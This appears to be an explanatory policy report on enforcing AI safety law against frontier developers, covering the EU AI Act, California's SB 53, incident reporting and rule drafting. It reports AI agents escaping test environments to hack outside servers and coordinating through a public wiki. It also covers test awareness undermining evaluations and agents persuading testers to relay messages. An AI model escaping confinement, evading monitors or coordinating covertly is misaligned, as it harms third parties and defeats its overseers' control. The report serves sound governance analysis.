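# Enforcing technical AI safety rules on software development

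## What enforcement involves and who can do it

Enforcing a technical safety rule on software means finding out that a program, or the way a company builds it, breaks a legal requirement, and making the company change it. Most law that touches software governs what people do with it. Computer-crime statutes, for example, punish hacking, and consumer law punishes sellers who lie about their products. A technical safety rule instead governs how developers build, test and secure software and how the software behaves when it runs. Makers of cars and aircraft have worked under such rules for decades. The rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are recent. The European Union's began to apply in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, so much of the evidence about enforcement still comes from older disputes over cars, operating systems and app stores.

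### Code, weights and training runs

Source code is the text programmers write to instruct a computer. Someone who knows the programming language can read it and, with patience, often find the line that causes a fault. Customers seldom receive it, because companies usually either keep the whole program on their own servers or ship only machine code. A program called a compiler produces the machine code by translating the source code into instructions a processor can execute.

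An AI model comes with some ordinary source code, but its behaviour depends mostly on its weights. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full text of California's frontier AI statute, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. A large model has billions of weights. Nobody can read through them as an engineer reads code and conclude that the model will refuse to help with a cyberattack, so testers mostly have to run the model and observe what it does.

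A training run is the computation that sets a model's weights. The developer's computers process a vast quantity of text and other data in batches, adjusting the weights slightly with each batch so that the model predicts the data a little better. Legislators use the number of arithmetic operations in this process as a rough measure of how capable a model is likely to be. SB 53 covers models that took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. That many operations would take about 3,200 years on one chip performing 10^15 operations a second, or about 116 days on 10,000 such chips. The European thresholds are lower. European Commission guidelines treat a model as "general-purpose" if it took more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, images or video. Heavier duties begin at 10^25, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code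 of practice*, and a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or expecting to reach it.

Once training ends, the developer can use the model inside the company, for instance to write software or to help train the next model. Lawyers and researchers call this internal use or internal deployment. GPT-4, for example, was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). If the developer later releases the model, it may keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests, in which case it can still alter or switch off the model for everyone. If it instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies.

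### Rules on building and rules on selling

When a rule covers selling software, an official can find the product through its advertisements, buy a copy and test it. A rule on using software usually comes into play after someone harms another person and the victim complains. When a rule covers building software, there is often no product on sale to test and no victim to complain. A developer that skips a required test breaks the rule on its own machines, perhaps months before any customer sees the product, and possibly only its own staff will ever know.

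AI software can also be dangerous before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A law that applied only once a product was on sale would not have covered the test.

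The EU AI Act is largely product law, and internal use fits it awkwardly. Article 2(8), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service. Yet the Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, and providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks throughout that lifecycle. These rules are compatible for a model that eventually goes on sale, because its provider's duties then also cover the development period. For a model that the company keeps to itself, the law is unsettled. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the Act does apply to internal use unless the company developed and uses the model solely for scientific research, but accepts that the Act does not expressly say so. The European Commission's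 *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives this reading some support, because the exception it describes for models that serve purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the potential of the most advanced models to do large-scale harm.

California's SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but it also explicitly requires the largest developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of that risk every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

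### The steps of enforcement

Building inspection illustrates these steps. A city adopts a *rule*, for example that cables inside walls must have a certain insulation. *Detection* happens when an inspector on a routine visit, or an electrician who has quarrelled with the builder, notices the wrong cable. The inspector then needs *access*, a legal right to enter the site and open the wall. Photographs and measurements provide the *proof*. The city issues an *order* to replace the cable and may stop work on the site in the meantime. The inspector returns for a *check on compliance* before the plasterer closes the wall.

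For an AI developer, the rule might require a test of a new model's hacking ability before staff start using it. An enforcer might learn of a breach from an incident report or an employee. It would then need access to test records, source code or the model itself, and would have to show that the test never took place or that the developer misreported the result. It might order new safeguards, more training or withdrawal of the model, and someone would have to test again to see whether the change had worked.

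The comparison fails on the three questions that enforcement over software depends on. The first is whether an enforcer can see a breach at all. A city knows where its building sites are because builders apply for permits, but none of the laws described below requires a developer to get a permit before a training run. The second is whether an enforcer can compel a change in time. A half-finished house stays where it is while lawyers argue, but a company can rewrite or copy software within hours, and a model can do damage in less. The third is whether enforcement can work at scale. A city has a countable number of sites and roughly enough inspectors to cover them, while programmers and their AI tools produce new code continuously all over the world.

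### The legal instruments

An administrative order is an instruction that a public authority issues under a power given by statute, without needing a judge's permission first. The company can challenge the order in court. The European Commission's main power to have an AI model changed is close to this. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the Commission may "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that fails to comply with the request risks a fine under another part of the Act.

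Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission decides on its own fines after it has sent the provider its preliminary findings and heard the reply, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the amount. In California, the attorney general must bring and win a civil action before a developer owes the state anything. Either payment punishes the company without changing its software, and a rich company may prefer to pay.

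An injunction does target the conduct, because it is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court, and a judge can penalize it further. Because a full case may take years, judges can also grant interim relief, a temporary order that applies until they decide. In American courts, a temporary restraining order typically lasts days or weeks, and a preliminary injunction lasts until judgment.

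SB 53 provides strong interim relief for employees but not for the state. A safety employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can ask for a temporary order by showing reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law. The judge must consider the chilling effect on colleagues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The section on the attorney general's penalties has no equivalent, but SB 53 leaves the state's other laws in place. In a November 2026 suit, the attorney general called OpenAI's practices a public nuisance and asked a court to make the company change them.

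A consent decree is a settlement that a judge adopts as a court order. If the company later violates the order, the enforcer can seek a contempt ruling without proving the original case. The European counterpart involves no court. A provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model providers. The Commission can then make the commitments binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to the commitments procedure in EU competition law.

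### Who holds which power in December 2026

| Enforcer | Law, and whom it covers | Main powers | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, for the European Commission | EU AI Act: providers of general-purpose AI models | Demand information and access to models; request fixes, withdrawal or recall; fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Powers began on 2 August 2026 |
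| California attorney general | SB 53: developers of models above 10^26 operations | Sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Law took effect on 1 January 2026 |
| New York Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act: frontier developers | Write detailed rules and enforce them | Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US federal government | No licensing statute for AI models; export-control law | Restrict the transfer of technology abroad | Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 |

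The EU AI Act sets two levels of duty for model providers. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Most of the relevant companies use a voluntary code of practice that explains these duties in more detail. Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed it. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers generally have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

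The Commission alone enforces these rules, while national authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. National enforcement started slowly. By March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 member states, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

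The sources differ on the maximum fine for a provider that withholds information or access. Christoph gives 1 percent of turnover, while the consolidated text of Article 101 sets the same 3 percent ceiling as for other violations. The alternative ceiling of €15 million matters only for providers with turnover below €500 million, because the higher of the two amounts applies.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the Commission prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail. So far it has requested information, sending its first formal requests in late August 2026. One set concerned safety and security, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory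 Powers*.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since had to answer questions about incidents in which their models reached outside systems from test environments. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations should open in December or January, though the Commission has confirmed only that it is studying the answers. The investigations would raise the question of how far the exemption for research and testing extends, since the incidents happened during tests.

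SB 53 also has two tiers. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

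Under SB 53, the state can penalise a large developer for departing from its own framework, so the company writes much of the technical rule that the attorney general enforces. A single maximum penalty is modest, at about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. The penalty section covers only large developers, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no penalty under SB 53 for failing to.

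New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, follows the same model. It requires developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. New York adds a standing regulator. Large developers will file disclosure statements every two years and pay assessments that fund the office in charge, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The Department of Financial Services may consider further reporting requirements. Legislators dropped a provision that would have required large developers to hire outside auditors.

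Congress has passed nothing comparable. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) still described an absence of comprehensive federal legislation on 2 December. The closest bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026 for developers of models above 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, areas that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover. In November Trahan published an outline, but not the full text, of a proposal that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its supporters will then have to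 reintroduce it.

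## Writing a rule that can be checked

Current laws leave most of the technical detail to the companies. A government that wants to specify it usually picks one of four forms of rule. A *design rule* requires the software to contain some feature, a *performance rule* forbids some result, and a *process rule* requires the company to follow a stated procedure. A *size threshold*, such as 10^26 training operations, decides which companies or models the other rules cover. An enforcer needs different evidence for each form, and developers can comply with each in a different way without making anyone safer.

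### Four forms of rule

Since April 2024, a British design rule has barred manufacturers of internet-connected consumer products from shipping every unit with the same default password. An official can check this by buying two units and comparing them. A manufacturer could obey that rule and still leave buyers exposed by using each unit's serial number as its password, so the drafters restricted that too. Design rules go out of date fastest when they name a technology. A rule that names an encryption method, for example, keeps companies on that method after someone has found a weakness in it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptographic standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic.

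Emission limits for cars are performance rules. A measurement above the limit proves a breach, and the limit can stay in force for years while engines change. The weakness of such rules is that a product may behave differently during the test. Volkswagen wrote engine software that recognised the official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during it. With AI models, this can happen without anyone intending it. Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour gave its Haiku 5.5 model a score of 3.19 and its larger Fable 5.2 a better score of 2.67, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautioned that models' growing awareness of being tested makes the results harder to interpret.

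SB 53's central duty is a process rule that requires a large developer to write a safety framework and follow it. A breach is fairly easy to prove because the evidence is usually a document or the lack of one. But a developer can carry out every step badly and still comply fully, for example by giving a test team one week for work that needs three months and then filing the report. Drafters can make a process rule go out of date more slowly by referring to the "state of the art" instead of listing steps, but an enforcer then has to prove what the state of the art was.

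A size threshold needs the least evidence, only a single total from the developer's computing records, but the one in SB 53 is already going out of date. SB 53 requires a transparency report only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that the company had used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June.

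California's advisers called thresholds imperfect but necessary in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), and urged lawmakers to prepare to replace the metric as well as the cutoff. An early draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Under the final law, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year from 2027 and can only recommend changes to the legislature, according to Mondaq. Anthropic's proposed federal framework would cover only companies that train very large models and also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

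### Measuring capability more directly

Computing power is a stand-in for capability, and researchers at the leading companies have looked for a better one. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, in documents it did not see in training. On OpenAI's main test set it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is now below 0.8. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

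Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but saw drawbacks in the limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. According to figures that IT之家 reproduces from Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.904 and its later model o3 had 0.902, yet they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

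Developers could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary documents is infinite and it satisfies any limit, however capable it is. An auditor who read the training code would notice such a crude trick. Other cases are less clear. For example, a company might change how it splits text into tokens for legitimate reasons or to get around the limit. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit because they think auditors would catch the worst abuses and the industry could amend the standard over time.

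### One goal in three drafts

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organisations' systems, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). SB 53 contains no rule against this, and OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). A legislature that wanted to bar AI agents under test from reaching the internet could write the rule in any of the first three forms.

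| Form | Draft rule | Evidence of a breach | How a developer could comply and still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A developer may test agents only on computers with no connection to any machine outside the test site. | A cable, wireless card or network setting that makes a connection | Staff carry the agent's output to a connected computer and run it there. |
| Performance | No agent under test may exchange data with a machine outside the test site. | A log entry, or a victim's records, showing one exchange | The agent persuades a tester to send a message for it. |
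| Process | Before each test, staff who did not build the test site must spend 40 hours trying to break out, then fix and record every weakness they find. | A missing, late or false record | The staff lack the skill to find the weakness that the agent later finds. |

An inspector can catch a breach of the design draft before any agent escapes. But the draft also bans tests of agents whose job is to browse the web, and developers would soon ask for exceptions. Where a test site is only a software partition in a shared data centre, an engineer can change its network settings in seconds, so passing an inspection one day is little evidence that the site complies the next.

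The performance draft would stay current longest because it mentions no particular equipment, but an enforcer can normally use it only after an escape. An agent able to escape may also be able to alter the log, so the draft needs a design requirement that the log be kept on a machine the agent cannot reach. The process draft yields evidence even when nothing goes wrong, but 40 hours may be enough for one generation of models and far too few for the next. If the staff work the required hours and the agent escapes anyway, the developer has broken no rule.

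A workable law would probably ban outside contact and require protected logs and a break-out exercise. Its drafters would still have to settle some awkward definitions. For instance, the rule should make clear whether an agent has reached the internet if it writes a file that an engineer opens a week later on a connected laptop.

### Rice's theorem

No method can reliably certify in advance, for programs in general, that a program will never connect to anything, although such a method would make enforcement simpler. In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what the program does and some programs have it while others lack it. "Never opens a network connection" is such a property if an attempt to connect counts as part of the program's output. A computer can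 check whether a program contains the word *connect*, because that property concerns only the text.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop or run for ever. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applied the procedure to its own text and then did the opposite of the prediction.

Suppose an inspector had a perfect checker for network connections. Take any program M, and write a new program N that first runs M with M's own connections blocked and then, if M ever stops, opens a connection. N connects exactly when M stops, so the checker's verdict on N would show whether M stops. Because this works for every M, the checker would solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable. Rice's general version replaces the connection with any behaviour that some program shows but a program that silently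 runs forever does not. If the silent program does show the behaviour, the same argument applies to the absence of that behaviour.

The theorem rules out a checker that handles every program, always finishes and never errs. Engineers work around this by giving up one of these demands. They can prove things about a particular program. In 2009, for example, researchers proved mathematically that the code of seL4, a small operating-system core, matched its specification. A checker can also reject any program it cannot verify. Linux does this with small programs that users ask to run inside its core, and it rejects some harmless ones. A law can take the same approach by requiring developers to write software that a checker can approve, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

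A single pass through a neural network is a fixed amount of arithmetic and always stops, so the obstacle to checking the model alone is the number of possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to test. Once an agent writes and runs its own code, it can produce any program, and Rice's theorem applies in full. Inspectors are therefore better off checking the software that confines the agent. A filter that drops every outgoing message can be a small program, and inspectors can check it without predicting what the agent will do, though any flaw in the filter could give the agent a way out.

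### How precise the law must be

A rule that engineers can check may still fail in court if its wording is unclear. Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, a judge can strike down a law as void for vagueness if it does not give people fair notice of what it forbids or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. Courts apply the doctrine most strictly to criminal laws and laws that affect speech. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court held economic regulation to a less strict standard, partly because businesses can be expected to look up the law before they act.

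This latitude extends to software. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursue the hotel company Wyndham over weak data security, after hackers broke into its systems three times. The FTC sued under a statute that bans "unfair" business practices but contains no security standard.

Judges demand much more precision from an order addressed to one company, because disobeying it is contempt. Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires every federal injunction to state its terms specifically and to describe the required or forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without referring to another document. LabMD, a medical laboratory, had exposed the records of about 9,300 patients through file-sharing software on an employee's computer, and the FTC ordered it to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. In 2018 a federal appeals court, treating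 the order much like an injunction, threw it out because it did not tell the company to do or stop doing anything in particular. A judge asked to punish disobedience would first have had to decide what reasonable security meant.

A legislature can therefore write in broad terms, but someone must turn those terms into specific instructions before a federal judge can enforce them. An order to "secure the test environment" would invite the objection LabMD raised, while an order to disconnect named servers from named networks by Friday would probably survive a challenge. The ban on referring to other documents also affects SB 53. A federal injunction that merely told a developer to follow its published framework would be open to challenge, so the judge would have to write the relevant promises into the order. California's state courts, under their own case law, also require an injunction to be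 clear enough to obey.

### Three Californian approaches

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, means doing what a careful company would have done in the circumstances. The standard therefore rarely goes out of date, and a developer cannot easily follow its wording while defeating its purpose. But developers and officials learn what it required only when a court decides, perhaps years later and after hearing experts on both sides. The bill would also have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing among other things that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public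 a false sense of security.

SB 53 followed in 2025 as a compromise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind it. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, but delay may leave people exposed, so the state lets companies design their own precautions and collects evidence on how well they work. A company's framework must cover ten subjects, including cybersecurity, the thresholds for judging a model dangerous, and the risks of internal use.

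Holding a company to its own published framework gives the attorney general a text to compare with the company's conduct, which is far easier than proving a lack of reasonable care. However, a company can reduce its risk of a violation by promising little, and it can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Its lawyers have good reason to prefer "we aim to" over "we will". The ban on materially false statements about compliance limits this practice somewhat, but it does not require a company to promise more.

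In November 2026, Newsom's administration proposed ending this reliance on the companies. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that licensed independent verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures, and that the proposal includes a power to shut models down in an emergency.

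The plan partly avoids the problem of rules going out of date, because a verifier can rewrite a test faster than a legislature can amend a statute. It also creates a new weakness, since the companies would prefer a lenient verifier. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told state senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report suggests that officials consider assigning the evaluations themselves.

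Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* adds that the companies would have to prove their compliance. If a company could not, a court could require that proof before the company developed models any further. This is like a checker that rejects anything it cannot analyze. These are still recommendations, and the legislature returns on 7 December.

### Measuring a cap on AI that builds AI

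The November report also recommends letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. As Wiblin describes it, companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research, and the state could limit that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, show in detail how a company might measure something close to this. The company would log every job on its chips, recording the user, chip type, time and the code or model involved. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs by purpose and estimate idle capacity. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In their worked example, research that makes models more capable takes 64 percent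 of computing power and serving customers takes 19 percent. The log also records which agent started each job, so an auditor could separate research that AI systems launch from research that people launch, a distinction California's cap would need.

Sorting the jobs is the hard part, because an experiment that improves a safety monitor may also teach a company how to train a better model. A company near its limit would be tempted to call such work safety research. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also helps safety, but they admit that they cannot define the category precisely. They also concede that a determined company could evade their basic method, for example by using chips outside its accounts. They estimate that stronger auditing could reduce the error to about 6 percent. A company slightly over its cap might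 still go undetected, because the excess would be smaller than the error.

A cap on a share also lets AI-run research grow as a company adds chips, and better logs would not fix this. A company limited to 20 percent of one million chips can use 200,000 for AI-run research. If it doubles its chips, it can use 400,000 without breaking the rule. The state could cap the absolute amount instead, but that cap would become outdated as algorithms improved, much as the 10^26 line has.

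IT之家 reports that Kaplan would combine several measures: tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up research, auditors stationed inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop the next. A combination would be harder to game than a single number, but also harder to write into an order. Lawmakers may not get as far as choosing between the two. Wiblin notes that when governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed the report, the parts he named did not include the cap.

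### When a rule begins to apply

A drafter must also choose which event makes a rule apply to a model. SB 53 covers a company once it begins to train a frontier model. The statute counts the computing power a developer intends to use, so budgets and plans can serve as evidence before the total passes 10^26 operations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of the new federal bills that Hashim and colleagues compare, would instead require a licence before release. Officials can easily see a release, but by then an agent may already have escaped from a test.

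Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act, which defines a general-purpose AI model, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Read alone, the definition exempts a model in training from the duties on providers until its launch, so the Act at first appears to make the same choice.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 greatly narrow the effect of this exemption, because they treat the model's life, and with it the duty to manage systemic risk, as beginning with the large pre-training run. The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can also fall during training. According to the Act's preamble, developers allocate computing power in advance and so can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. On a literal reading, a company may have to report a model that the definition does not yet cover.

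European law on agents under test works best after the event and for models that reach customers, because the law remains unsettled for models that a company keeps to itself. To make the internet rule apply on the day of the test, a legislature would have to name the test itself as the trigger, for example the first time a developer lets an agent run commands on a computer.

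## Detecting a breach while software is still being built

A regulator cannot see a developer's test machines, so it cannot enforce a rule about testing until someone outside the company learns what happened on them. The information can come from the company, an employee, a victim or the physical traces of a large computation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The incident tested most of these channels at once.

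### Notification before release

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models at or approaching 10^25 operations to notify the Commission within two weeks and include the information that proves the figure. A provider may also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission learns of a model that its provider has not reported, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk.

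When a company notifies the AI Office, officials learn that a large model exists or soon will, which is enough for them to start asking questions. They don't learn whether staff ran a required test. The company also calculates its own training compute, and officials have no other figure to check it against. Models below the compute threshold need no notification, however capable they are.

The United States briefly had a similar duty. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and any computing cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 did not replace this duty, so a developer need not tell the state that training has begun.

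### Incident reports

SB 53's 15-day and 24-hour deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident". The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, lists four kinds. Three involve harm that has already occurred: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with model weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". New York and Illinois use the same definition.

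Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that a developer often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether risk has risen, until someone has investigated, so the law makes reporting depend on information that reports should produce. They propose that companies report anything unexpected that reveals advanced capabilities or a security failure, sending a brief notice first and the details later.

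A report under SB 53 needs only the date, a short plain statement of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, but, as Mondaq points out, the statute does not define "discover". A company whose engineers have seen strange log entries but do not yet know what they mean can argue that it has not yet discovered an incident.

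California's November 2026 proposals would cut the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours and widen the range of reportable incidents, according to CalMatters. The wider range matters more, because a shorter deadline has no effect on incidents the law doesn't cover. Governor Newsom had already asked officials, in a September order, how to cover loss-of-control incidents.

The EU's reporting duty is broader and vaguer. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice gives them two days from becoming aware of an incident to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's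 *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that this list omits misbehavior by a model that neither breaches security nor causes measurable harm.

Companies and officials also disagree about what is serious enough to report. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the AI Office knew of the "RubyGems" incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. There are few precedents for settling such questions. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports on general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

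### Quarterly reports on internal use

Large developers send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months. These summaries are the only regular source of information about unreleased models. They cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the statute sets no minimum standard for an assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty of this kind gives companies a reason to assess less, because they will then find less to report.

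An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to the California Legislature's analysis, but the final law keeps the summaries confidential, and only staff in the office with a specific need may see them. The statute lets the office pass incident reports and employees' reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government. That permission does not cover the internal-use summaries, although early signs of trouble are most likely to appear in them.

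Three months is also a long time in software development. In the Hugging Face case, 69 days passed between the first note that one agent left for others and the day OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in. A summary sent in early May would have contained nothing about the incident, and the next would have arrived after the news was public. The November proposals would add regular disclosure of how much computing power a company uses to automate AI development.

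### Employees

An employee can tell a regulator that a test was never run, which no victim or outside measurement would reveal. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer is breaking the statute or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send employees who use it monthly updates on the investigation.

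If the company retaliates, the employee must show, on the balance of probabilities, that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. The employee therefore does not have to prove what a manager was thinking.

This protection does not cover many of the people who might notice a breach. The legislature removed contractors from the bill, though they often build and run test systems. The law also excludes former employees, and the November panel recommended adding both groups. An engineer on an unrelated team who sees an agent reach the internet can rely only on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegality and may not help if what the engineer saw was dangerous but lawful.

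Whistleblower protection is wider in the EU. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it also protects contractors and former workers. The AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

Even a well-protected employee has to recognise the danger. In May 2026 a team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. A team member who reported this to the state then would have needed grounds to link it to a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, or to a breach of the company's own framework.

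### Victims and outside researchers

A victim has its own records, which the developer cannot edit, and a strong reason to check them. But a victim can help only when a breach reaches someone else's computers and they notice it, as Hugging Face's security engineers did.

Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used the German site DseWiki, a collaborative reference for programmers, as a noticeboard. Four outside researchers later counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The public learned of this only in September. The Commission then confirmed that it had a report from OpenAI but did not disclose when the company had sent it (Euronews, 2026). Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether the reporting duty worked or whether OpenAI sent its report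 because the researchers were about to publish.

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed records of more than 140,000 past test runs and found three in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. A regulator could require this kind of search, which would not depend on a victim noticing the breach.

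### Signals from computing power

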